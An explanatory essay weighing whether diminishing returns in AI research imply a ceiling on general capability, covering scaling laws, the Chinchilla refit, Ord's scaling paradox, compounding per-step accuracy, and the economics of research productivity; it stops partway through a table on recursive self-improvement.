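# Do diminishing returns in AI research predict a ceiling on general capability?

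## The inference and what it assumes

Returns diminish when each added unit of effort, data or computing brings a smaller gain than the one before. People who build AI systems often find that a year's work on a method yields a large improvement and a second year yields a small one. Some of them, and many of their readers, conclude that AI's general capability must be near its limit. General capability is how well one system does across a wide range of tasks, including tasks its makers never trained it for.

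Inferring a ceiling on general capability from diminishing returns requires several assumptions, because these returns are observed for a given method on a given task, while the conclusion covers anything a machine might do. People who draw this inference rarely state those assumptions.

The claim is still current. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (November 2026) relayed the view of Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) is hitting limits. Two weeks later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that one central measure of OpenAI's models had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

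### Marcus, Sutskever and Russell

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), argued in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited research on models larger than OpenAI's GPT-3, in which scaling had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with the older technique of manipulating symbols by explicit rules, as ordinary software does. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus declared that pure scaling had failed, citing Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's AI company that used 15 times as much computing as its predecessor and still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. He allowed that scaling might be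 part of the answer, but thought the field would probably also need "genuinely new ideas".

The newsletter Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* describes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as perhaps the most influential proponent of scaling. Yet in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he predicted that what developers were then doing "will go some distance and then peter out". He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He thought the underlying problem was that models generalise far worse than people do. They need much more data to learn something, and what they learn carries over less reliably to new situations. He wanted a return to basic research and had in mind a principle of learning that he declined to describe. He expected a system that learns as well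 as a person in 5 to 20 years.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* that since soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, "the gains from scaling have been incremental and expensive". He helped organise a survey in which most of the AI researchers who replied doubted that scaling would lead to human-level AI. Russell attributes the slowdown to how the networks store what they learn. He regards them as large feedforward circuits, in which signals run one way from input to output, and argues that such circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately. The experts in the same article see more promise in probabilistic programming, where a program specifies how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

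So the three agree that one way of building AI has begun to yield less, but they disagree about why and what to do next. None of them argues that every possible machine would meet the same limit.

### How developers make and measure a language model

The method in dispute produces large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build them in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text, such as "water boils at a hundred", and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually comes next, and repeats this over a very large body of text. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the many other techniques in modern AI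 are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces.

Loss measures the error in those forecasts. For a single forecast, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Pretraining loss is the average loss over text that the model has not seen, and lower is better. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, which is the constant *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely continuations.

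Loss cannot fall to zero on ordinary text, because nobody can be certain which name a novelist will pick for the next character. But it falls in a regular way as developers scale up. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing used to train it. Marcus traces much of the enthusiasm for scaling to a 2020 OpenAI paper that reported such relationships, some of which held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

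After pretraining comes reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning, or learning from scores. Developers give the model problems whose answers they can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. In the simple version that Sutskever described to Patel, the model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to reach a solution, and the solution's grade becomes the training signal for every step. The model therefore learns nothing from a long problem until it has proposed an answer. Developers also have to choose which kinds of problem to include, whereas pretraining used "everything", and Sutskever thinks this difference matters a good deal. He suspects that developers take inspiration from the tests on which they want their next model to do well.

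A model with this training can also use more computing on a problem by working longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made this approach prominent. Obsolete reports an older example from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who said that letting a poker program compute for 20 seconds on a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

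Finally, developers and customers run the finished model as an agent. They connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, give it a goal, and let it repeatedly act and check the result, sometimes for hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a tester who says one of OpenAI's newest models can bring in many subordinate agents on a long task and manage them pretty well. Two hours into building a video game level, the model stopped with a question about which of two obscurely named video files a reviewer's clips belonged in.

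Researchers measure the results with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In ARC-AGI, a well-known benchmark, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids that follow a hidden pattern, and the model has to produce the grid that completes it. ARC-AGI's designers meant it to test flexible reasoning on problems outside a model's training. When OpenAI's o3 model scored far above its predecessors, some researchers saw a breakthrough. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht objected, in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, that there is "nothing about ARC that's general".

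Reasoning training, longer thinking and better tools can all raise a model's benchmark scores without changing the pretraining loss of the underlying model. A claim that "progress" is slowing therefore needs to specify which measure it refers to.

### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. Gains per unit of effort are shrinking.
2. Shrinking gains mean that a limit is near.
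3. The measure on which gains are shrinking tracks ability, and not only performance on the test.
4. What holds for these tasks holds for other tasks.
5. What holds for this method holds for its successors.
6. Practitioners (people who build, train or study AI systems at first hand) are well placed to tell.

Conclusion: general capability has a ceiling, a level that AI cannot pass however much anyone spends.

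Premise 1 is an empirical claim with two readings. In a November 2024 post on the blog Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner compared a language model to an economics student. A student who fully absorbs ten well-chosen textbooks knows quite a lot. After a hundred more, the student would not know ten times as much, and Sumner doubted it would be even twice as much. A commenter called gwern replied that developers had always known this, and that the scaling laws they used to plan their models already included diminishing returns. On gwern's account, only a shortfall beyond the predicted one would be news. "Gains are shrinking" can therefore mean either that progress is slowing as the scaling laws predict or that new models are falling short of those predictions.

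Premise 2 is an inference from how fast something is improving to the level at which it will stop improving.

Premise 3 shifts the subject from a score to an ability. Marcus rejected a version of this premise in Nautilus, where he wrote that the measures that had improved with scale, chiefly word prediction, did not capture genuine comprehension. Someone who holds that view of a rising score cannot easily treat the same score as a measure of intelligence once it levels off.

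Premises 4 and 5 widen the claim. Premise 4 extends it from tasks where a team may see its returns shrink, such as programming, to legal drafting, laboratory work and tasks that nobody has thought to test. Premise 5 extends it from current techniques to whatever replaces them, and the people most often quoted in support of the inference do not support this step. Marcus proposes hybrids and Sutskever an undisclosed principle, each as a successor that would get past the limit he describes. The newsletter Obsolete drew the same distinction in November 2024, at the height of the talk about a wall. It said that returns to scaling up pretraining seemed to be levelling off, and treated this as a narrower matter than deep learning in general hitting a wall.

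The last premise, unlike the others, concerns testimony. If a reader trusts practitioners only on what they have measured, their testimony supports premise 1, and premises 2 to 5 need support from elsewhere. A reader who trusts their judgement about the future of the field may accept the conclusion on their word without examining the steps in between.

### Ceilings of a test, a method, a field and any machine

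A claim about a ceiling is incomplete unless it specifies what the ceiling applies to. In November 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", a remark Marcus cites as one of the first signs that pure scaling was running out. Andreessen was describing the models of the day, but a listener could easily think he meant AI in general.

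The narrowest claim is that a test has a ceiling. No system can score more than 100 per cent, and if the answer key contains mistakes, a system that answers every question correctly will score less than that. To support this claim, a researcher has to check how close the best systems are to full marks and whether the questions they still miss have sound answers.

A ceiling of a method is a level that the method never passes, however much data and computing it uses. Russell's point about circuits is an argument for one. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, also argued for one when he forecast, in remarks reported by Fortune (2025), that merely scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. One way to support such a claim is to show a curve that approaches a fixed value and give a reason to think that the fitted value is real and that the missing ability lies beyond it.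 The other is to show from how the method works that some ability is out of its reach at any size.

The third claim concerns the whole field at present levels of spending. This ceiling is conditional, since more money might lift it. Brown had cost in mind when he asked whether developers would really train models at hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and Obsolete quotes him as adding, "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down." Marcus (2026) similarly warns in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that models may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions going into them. The evidence for this claim is largely economic, and would have to cover what each further gain costs, how much investors and governments will pay, and how often researchers find cheaper methods.

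By far the largest of the four claims is that there is a ceiling for any possible machine. It would need support from physics, mathematics or the nature of intelligence, because it must apply to machines that nobody has designed yet. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers has argued from the physical limits of computing hardware, which is at least the right type of evidence. If the proposed ceiling lies below human ability, its defenders also have to explain what brains do that no machine could. Sutskever told Patel that the way people learn is "a proof that it can be done", though he allowed that neurons might do more computing than researchers think, which would make the task harder.

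### Slower, stopped, or stopped short of people

People also confuse different forecasts about the pace of progress. The mildest is that progress will slow. Sumner reached this conclusion in Econlib, arguing that highly general AI may arrive more slowly than some of its proponents expect. To support this forecast, a forecaster has to choose a measure and a period and show that the rate is falling. The forecaster also needs reason to think that effort won't grow fast enough to compensate, since twice the work at half the return leaves the pace unchanged.

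The stronger claim, that progress will stop, requires gains to shrink to zero or nearly zero and stay there, along every route researchers might try. A plateau, meaning a period in which a measured quantity stops rising for whatever reason, does not establish this on its own, because the cause might be temporary, such as a shortage of chips, a failed training run or a test on which systems already score near the maximum.

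The claim "Progress will stop below human level" also specifies where progress will stop, so it requires a scale that covers both people and machines, and an estimate of where on that scale the limit falls. Choosing the scale is hard. Writers often use "artificial general intelligence" for a machine at or above human level, and OpenAI's founding charter, as Patel paraphrased it in the interview, describes a system that can do every job a person can. But earlier in the same conversation, Sutskever argued that a human being is not an AGI, because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies instead on continuing to learn.

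Sutskever's own forecast is hard to place among the three. "Peter out" sounds like stopping, but in the same answer he expected current methods to keep improving. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he posted a clarification three days after the interview appeared, saying that scaling would keep delivering improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. On this account, current methods keep getting better but never acquire the ability to learn as people do. Whether that amounts to stopping below human level depends on which abilities are measured. Patel took it as obvious that models already beat the average person at language, mathematics and coding. Sutskever did not dispute this, but still thought a teenager with ten hours of driving practice was the better learner.

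## How shrinking gains differ from a ceiling

Premise 2 does not hold in general, because returns can diminish with or without a ceiling. If we add 1, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each addition is smaller than the last, but the total eventually passes any number. If we instead add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, halving the addition each time, the total never exceeds 2.

### Three curves that flatten

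Researchers usually plot AI progress against the computing used, and three shapes are common. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. Each increase takes more computing than the last, so the gain per unit of computing shrinks, but the score has no ceiling. On a power law that falls to a floor, each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the error remaining above the floor. An S-curve rises slowly at first, speeds up and then flattens towards a ceiling.

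The table below applies all three to an invented score. C is the amount of computing used, as a multiple of the amount used in the first experiment. For the power law, the score is 150 minus an error that falls towards zero, so the error's floor of zero gives the score a ceiling of 150.

| Curve | Formula | C = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
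| Logarithm | 30 + 6 × log₁₀(C) | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 | 66 | 102 | none |
| Power law | 150 − 120/C^0.0235 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 | 63 | 87 | 150 |
| S-curve | 78/(1 + 1.587/C^0.1336) | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 | 62 | 75 | 78 |

A team that had run only the first four experiments would have the same scores, to the nearest point, whichever curve it was on. It would be right to say that returns had diminished, since the last six points took a hundred times as much extra computing as the first six. But it would have no grounds to infer a ceiling of 78 or to rule one out. Even after another thousandfold increase in computing, the highest and lowest curves are only four points apart, and ordinary test noise could hide that gap.

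### Diminishing returns in the scaling laws

Gwern mentioned built-in diminishing returns, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI paper behind much of the enthusiasm for scaling, shows how steep they are. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. When they chose the best model size for each computing budget, the loss was proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05.

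That exponent is small. Multiplying the computing by k multiplies the loss by k^−0.05, so doubling the computing lowers the loss by about 3.4 per cent, and ten times the computing lowers it by about 11 per cent. Halving the loss requires k^0.05 to equal 2, which takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computing. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale".

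They also expected the trend to end, because a pure power law heads towards zero loss, which is impossible on ordinary text. Two of the trends in their equations contradicted each other at roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations of training and a trillion parameters. They conjectured that Transformer language models, the type they were studying, might reach their best performance there, but warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. GPT-4 later used about 2 × 10^25 operations, by the estimate in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), and was a clear advance on GPT-3.

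The contradiction came from their training recipe, in which developers spend most of any extra computing on larger models and let the data grow slowly. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same computing as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it was trained on more than four times as much data and outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. So the 2020 estimate of a ceiling depended on a recipe that other researchers improved within about two years.

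Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a formula with an explicit floor:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and predicts). The term A/N^a is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. Both shrink towards zero as developers increase N and D, leaving E, which researchers call the irreducible loss. The paper's printed values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

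Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce those constants. They had no access to the original measurements, so they recovered 240 usable data points by reading the position and colour of each dot on a published chart. Their best fit differed from the original. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the experiments instead of summing them. Rounding the exponents in print had made the original fit worse still. The first five rows of the table give the constants, with the original exponents to three decimal places, and the last two rows are calculated from the constants.

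| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss above E | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Computing needed to halve the loss above E | about 88 times | about 49 times |

The two fits give different estimates of how much further the loss could fall. A model like Chinchilla was 0.23 above the floor, E, in the first fit and 0.16 above it in the second. Both values of E are below every loss on the chart's colour scale, which ran from 2.00 to 5.00. Nobody had observed the floor, and both estimates of it came from extending a curve.

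Later tests show that such extensions are risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well, but that its predictions get worse as the target models use more computing than the models it was fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival. On one collection of training runs, the two formulas accounted for 99.5 and 99.8 per cent of the variation in loss. For both, however, errors were at least three times as large far outside the fitted range as within it. A good fit over the observed range is therefore weak evidence about where a curve ends.

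### What irreducible loss limits

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the loss of an ideal predictor, which knows the true probability of every continuation. Even that predictor has some loss. Suppose a story reads "She rolled the die and got a". The best possible forecast gives each of the six numbers a probability of one sixth, so its loss on the next word is the natural logarithm of 6, about 1.79. More intelligence would not lower that figure, because the roll is random.

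For other text, greater skill improves prediction almost without limit. If a web page listed enormous numbers, each followed by its prime factors, a machine that could factor them would predict the page almost perfectly, while one that could not would do little better than guess. A model at the floor would predict all text as well as possible, which would require abilities that no mathematician has.

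Pages like that make up a tiny share of what people write, so learning to factor would barely lower the average loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared this with the smooth growth of an economy, which doesn't reveal the particular technologies behind it. They also imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text. The loss would rise by a constant amount while the model's ability stayed the same. The meaningful figure would then be the distance from the floor, and even a small reduction in that distance might accompany a large improvement in quality. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

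Those two values are below 1.69 because OpenAI measured them on different text. Irreducible loss depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens, so no single floor applies to all language models.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much models gain from work other than pretraining. It compares reasoning models whose developers publish their parameters, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Among models with equally good pretraining loss, scores still rose 52 per cent as fast over time as among the best open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent, so ability evidently can improve without a lower loss. Ivanov was unsure whether the figure would carry over to closed models such as OpenAI's.

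Loss does carry information about ability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate. If a model reached the loss floor for some body of text, further pretraining on similar text would not improve it. That would be a ceiling for one method on one kind of data. To make further progress, developers would have to change the data or the method, and the floor doesn't indicate how much either change would help.

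### How the unit changes the curve

Whether returns diminish depends partly on the unit used to measure them. If four successive systems answer 50, 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent of questions correctly, the gains are 40 points, then 9, then 0.9, and a chart of the scores flattens quickly. But the same systems average one mistake in every 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 questions, and a chart of those figures curves steeply upwards.

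Neither chart is false. A test score ranks systems, but the step from 50 to 60 per cent may not represent the same gain in ability as the step from 80 to 90. A claim that progress is slowing depends on the size of those steps, so a forecaster who makes it needs a reason to prefer one unit of measurement, such as what users lose when the system makes a mistake.

Under the 2020 scaling law, halving the loss takes a million times as much computing. Under the 2022 law, halving the part of the loss above a constant floor takes 49 or 88 times as much, depending on whose constants one uses. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained on different text, but much of the difference arises because the first calculation halves the total loss and the second halves only the part above the floor. If that part is a third of the total, cutting it by 10 per cent lowers the total by only about 3 per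 cent, so progress on it looks slow when measured by the total loss.

Changing the unit of measurement can turn a slowdown into an acceleration, but it doesn't change which questions a system answers. A system that never answers more than 78 questions on a 100-question test has that limit in any unit. This is another reason why the slope of a curve and the existence of a ceiling need separate evidence.

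### Ord's scaling paradox

*The Scaling Paradox*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues from the resources that each improvement consumes, which are harder to rescale than accuracy. Researchers can choose how to express accuracy, but they still have to obtain the electricity and chips.

His first example is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Accuracy on hard school mathematics problems rises in a nearly straight line, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the amount of computing by a constant factor. Computer scientists usually take such exponential growth as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least by the method in use.

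Ord then uses the 2020 scaling law, defining accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, and finds that the computing required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Methods that computer scientists regard as practical rarely involve powers above 3. He also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computing as its predecessor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he acknowledged that developers had managed one millionfold increase in computing and one halving of the loss, but said that after another halving or two, "probably it's game over".

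Ord argues that algorithmic improvements lower the whole cost curve without making it any less steep. By the estimates he uses, they cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 every year. Magic, an AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese system, with about 50 times less computing. Under the 2020 law, putting a saving of that size back into training would lower the loss by about 18 per cent, which is a considerable gain, but would leave the exponent unchanged.

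However, the figure of 20 depends on how Ord measures accuracy. His measure includes the irreducible loss, which no method can remove. Measuring accuracy by the removable loss alone gives powers of about 6.5 with Hoffmann's constants and 5.6 with Besiroglu's. These are still steep by Ord's standard, so his objection holds in a weaker form. He also observes that the curve in the 2022 paper bends, so improvement takes even more compute than a power law predicts. An irreducible loss would produce such a bend.

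Ord does not infer a ceiling on capability from diminishing returns. He says progress was impressive despite poor returns because there was a great deal of room to increase spending, and the benefits might justify doing so. A model's financial return could grow much faster than its technical score. A developer could then pay for each training run with the profits from the last, until power, chips or data ran short. Ord adds that humans learn without an internet's worth of text, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist.

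Ord's argument is serious, but it is best read as support for a ceiling at a given level of spending. He extended it to reasoning training in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), where he argued that most of the gains come from letting the model think for longer. Developers pay for training once, but they or their customers pay for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. A forecast would require knowing what the next improvement is worth as well as what it costs, and the loss can be used to estimate only the cost.

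### How small gains compound

The value of an improvement can grow quickly when a task has many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and that one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is p multiplied by itself t times, or p^t. To find the length H at which the model succeeds half the time, set p^H = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

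H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Accuracy rises by 9 percentage points between the first two rows, then by 0.9, then by 0.09, while task length grows about tenfold each time. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can finish.

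The same formula shows that each doubling of task length requires a smaller rise in accuracy per step than the last, from 50 per cent to 71, then 84, then 92. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to reconcile two observations: scores on short questions were levelling off, while the evaluator METR found that the length of software task that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months.

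The effect is weak at low accuracy. When a model's per-step accuracy rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the length of task it can finish half the time grows from 1 step to about 1.4. The benefit also depends on how much reliability a user demands. A model that finishes 693-step tasks half the time can finish 99 per cent of tasks only if they are no longer than 10 steps.

Compounding does not remove a ceiling either. If accuracy per step never rose above 99.5 per cent, task length would stop growing at about 138 steps. And if the model cannot do one necessary step at all, it will fail the task however accurate it is on the others. But the formula does show that a small remaining gain in accuracy need not mean a small gain in usefulness.

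### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They wanted to separate carrying out a plan from devising one, so they supplied everything the models needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without working through the problem first.

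The researchers tested seven open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even for the best model, the largest Qwen3, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 per cent accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though nearly all of them found the first turn easy, and the improvement with size did not seem to diminish. The researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each family.

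Accuracy fell as the task went on, and there were two possible causes. The models might cope badly with long conversations, or their earlier mistakes might lead them to make more. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the record of previous turns to include a chosen proportion of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

Both causes contributed. Even with a perfect record, the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, and scaling up largely removed this decline. Models also did worse the more errors the record contained, and this problem persisted even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the likeliest continuation of a text will follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

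With reasoning training, the Qwen3 models' accuracy held steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

The team also measured the longest list of numbers a model could add up in one turn with at least 80 per cent success. Large models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3, could not get beyond six. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If accuracy per step were constant, 120 and 2,176 steps would correspond to accuracies of about 99.81 and 99.99 per cent, a difference that would be hard to detect with a short test.

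So the simple formula was too optimistic for models that answered directly, and a change of training method fixed much of the problem. In other settings the formula may be too pessimistic, because a model that notices and corrects its mistakes does not fail at the first one. Ord has proposed that a constant failure rate may describe real tasks fairly well. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he argues that a fixed chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human can explain why AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks.

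Adding numbers from a dictionary is also far simpler than most work. An agent that books travel or repairs software has many possible actions and more than one acceptable plan, and some steps are harder than others. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. Their experiment is good evidence that scores on short questions can stay flat while performance on long ones improves greatly, but it doesn't show that the gains will continue.

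### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The same arithmetic is relevant to a dispute about whether large models acquire some abilities suddenly. On some tests, scores stay near zero as models grow and then rise sharply. Some researchers see a real change in what the models can do, while others attribute the jump to how the tests are scored.

Suppose an arithmetic problem takes ten steps and is marked correct only if every step is right. As accuracy per step rises from 50 to 70, 80, 90 and 95 per cent, the share of problems solved rises from 0.1 to 3, 11, 35 and 60 per cent. The ability seems to appear suddenly in a chart of final scores, even though accuracy per step has improved steadily. A researcher can test whether a particular jump comes from the scoring by giving credit for partly correct answers and seeing whether the jump disappears.

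A jump that disappears under partial credit may still matter to users, because a sum that is nine-tenths right is of little use to them. One such case also would not show that every jump is a product of the scoring. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left open whether jumps are real changes in capability or products of the scoring when they wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

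## Research that needs more effort for each advance

Economists make premise 1 exact by defining research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the research effort spent on it. If a field improves by 10 per cent a year with 100 researchers, and later by 10 per cent a year with 200, its research productivity has halved. People in the field would be right to say that advances had become harder to make, even though progress had not slowed.

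### Computer chips since the 1970s

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as research effort, measured by the effective number of researchers, multiplied by research productivity. In every industry, product and firm they examined, effort was rising substantially while productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. By the time they wrote, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

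An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, or about one a decade. Chip density doubled about every two years over the same period, or about twenty times in all. About a dozen of those doublings came after 1990, so an engineer who concluded that year from falling productivity that density was near its limit would have been wrong. The industry kept its pace by adding researchers, which no industry can do at that rate forever. A forecaster can use falling productivity to work out how fast research effort has to grow to maintain the pace, but not to predict whether it will grow that fast.

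Some economists dispute measuring progress in percentages. An OECD volume gives the example of crop yields that rise by the same absolute amount each year under constant research effort. As yields grow, that amount becomes a smaller percentage of the total, and the growth rate falls from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues would count this as ideas getting harder to find. Their critics reply that each year of research still adds the same amount to yields.

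### Machine learning before ChatGPT

Tamay Besiroglu asked the same question about machine learning in *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to the economist Matt Clancy's newsletter, What's New Under the Sun, Besiroglu measured effort by counting the different authors who published papers on a topic. He measured progress by results on widely accepted benchmarks, such as accuracy at classifying a standard set of images, with 56 such measures for computer vision alone. He then used a statistical model to estimate research productivity. Effort had grown, but progress had not visibly sped up, so each author was contributing less to it.

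A head count is a crude measure of research effort because it gives a first-year student the same weight as the inventor of a new architecture. Besiroglu finished the study two years before ChatGPT appeared, so anyone who inferred a ceiling from its finding would have done so just before the field's most famous advances.

One possible cause is the burden of knowledge, which means that as a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* reports decent evidence that this burden is increasing in AI, but notes that growing resources could offset it. The burden falls on human researchers, and would not affect an AI that could absorb the literature almost instantly.

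### The NanoGPT speedrun

Returns should be most likely to run out when many clever people work on a single narrow target. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest of this kind, in which contributors try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training ends when the model's loss on a standard collection of web text falls to 3.28. Contributors may change almost anything about the training recipe.

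In April, METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. The records came from 36 contributors and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Trivial and moderately difficult changes accounted for about 21-fold of it. However, deep ideas appeared late as well as early. Only one of the first 20 records rested on an idea invented for the contest, compared with a third of the later records. The early idea was Muon, a method of adjusting a network's weights during training, which the developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 later adopted.

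A second study by METR estimated the labour cost of the records. The researchers interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the hours spent on each record. Until about the 19th record, each 1 per cent of speedup cost roughly $200. After that it cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work. To the researchers' surprise, the cost then stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

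Much of the early drop came about because the first contributors mostly imported techniques that other people had already developed, and an invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1 per cent saved as an imported one. The trend again depends on the unit. One per cent of 3 minutes is 1.8 seconds and one per cent of 1.5 minutes is 0.9 seconds, so a contributor who counted seconds saved per hour of work would have seen returns halve while the percentage saved per hour held steady.

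These estimates are shaky. One contributor remembered spending 40 hours on a record that the language model had guessed took about 7, and nobody counted the people who tried but never set a record. The two interviewees said that remaining ideas become scarcer, but their own tools and intuition had improved enough to make up for it. METR doubts that such improvements would keep making up for the scarcity over a wider range.

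### The idea-production equation

Economists usually describe all this with a model that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In words, the improvement that researchers make each year depends on how much effort they put in and on how much they have already achieved. In symbols:

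dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if people get in each other's way, so that doubling the team less than doubles the work done. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, R^λ/A^β. When β is above zero, growth slows as A rises unless research effort rises too.

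The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When effort and output both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort. Chip density doubled about twenty times while effort doubled about four times, so r for chips is near 5. Research productivity falls at any finite value of r, so "ideas are getting harder to find" can be true whether r is very high or very low.

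The value of r becomes critical when AI does the research. Suppose that AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research, that doubling their efficiency doubles the research they can do, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If λ is 1, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.5 |
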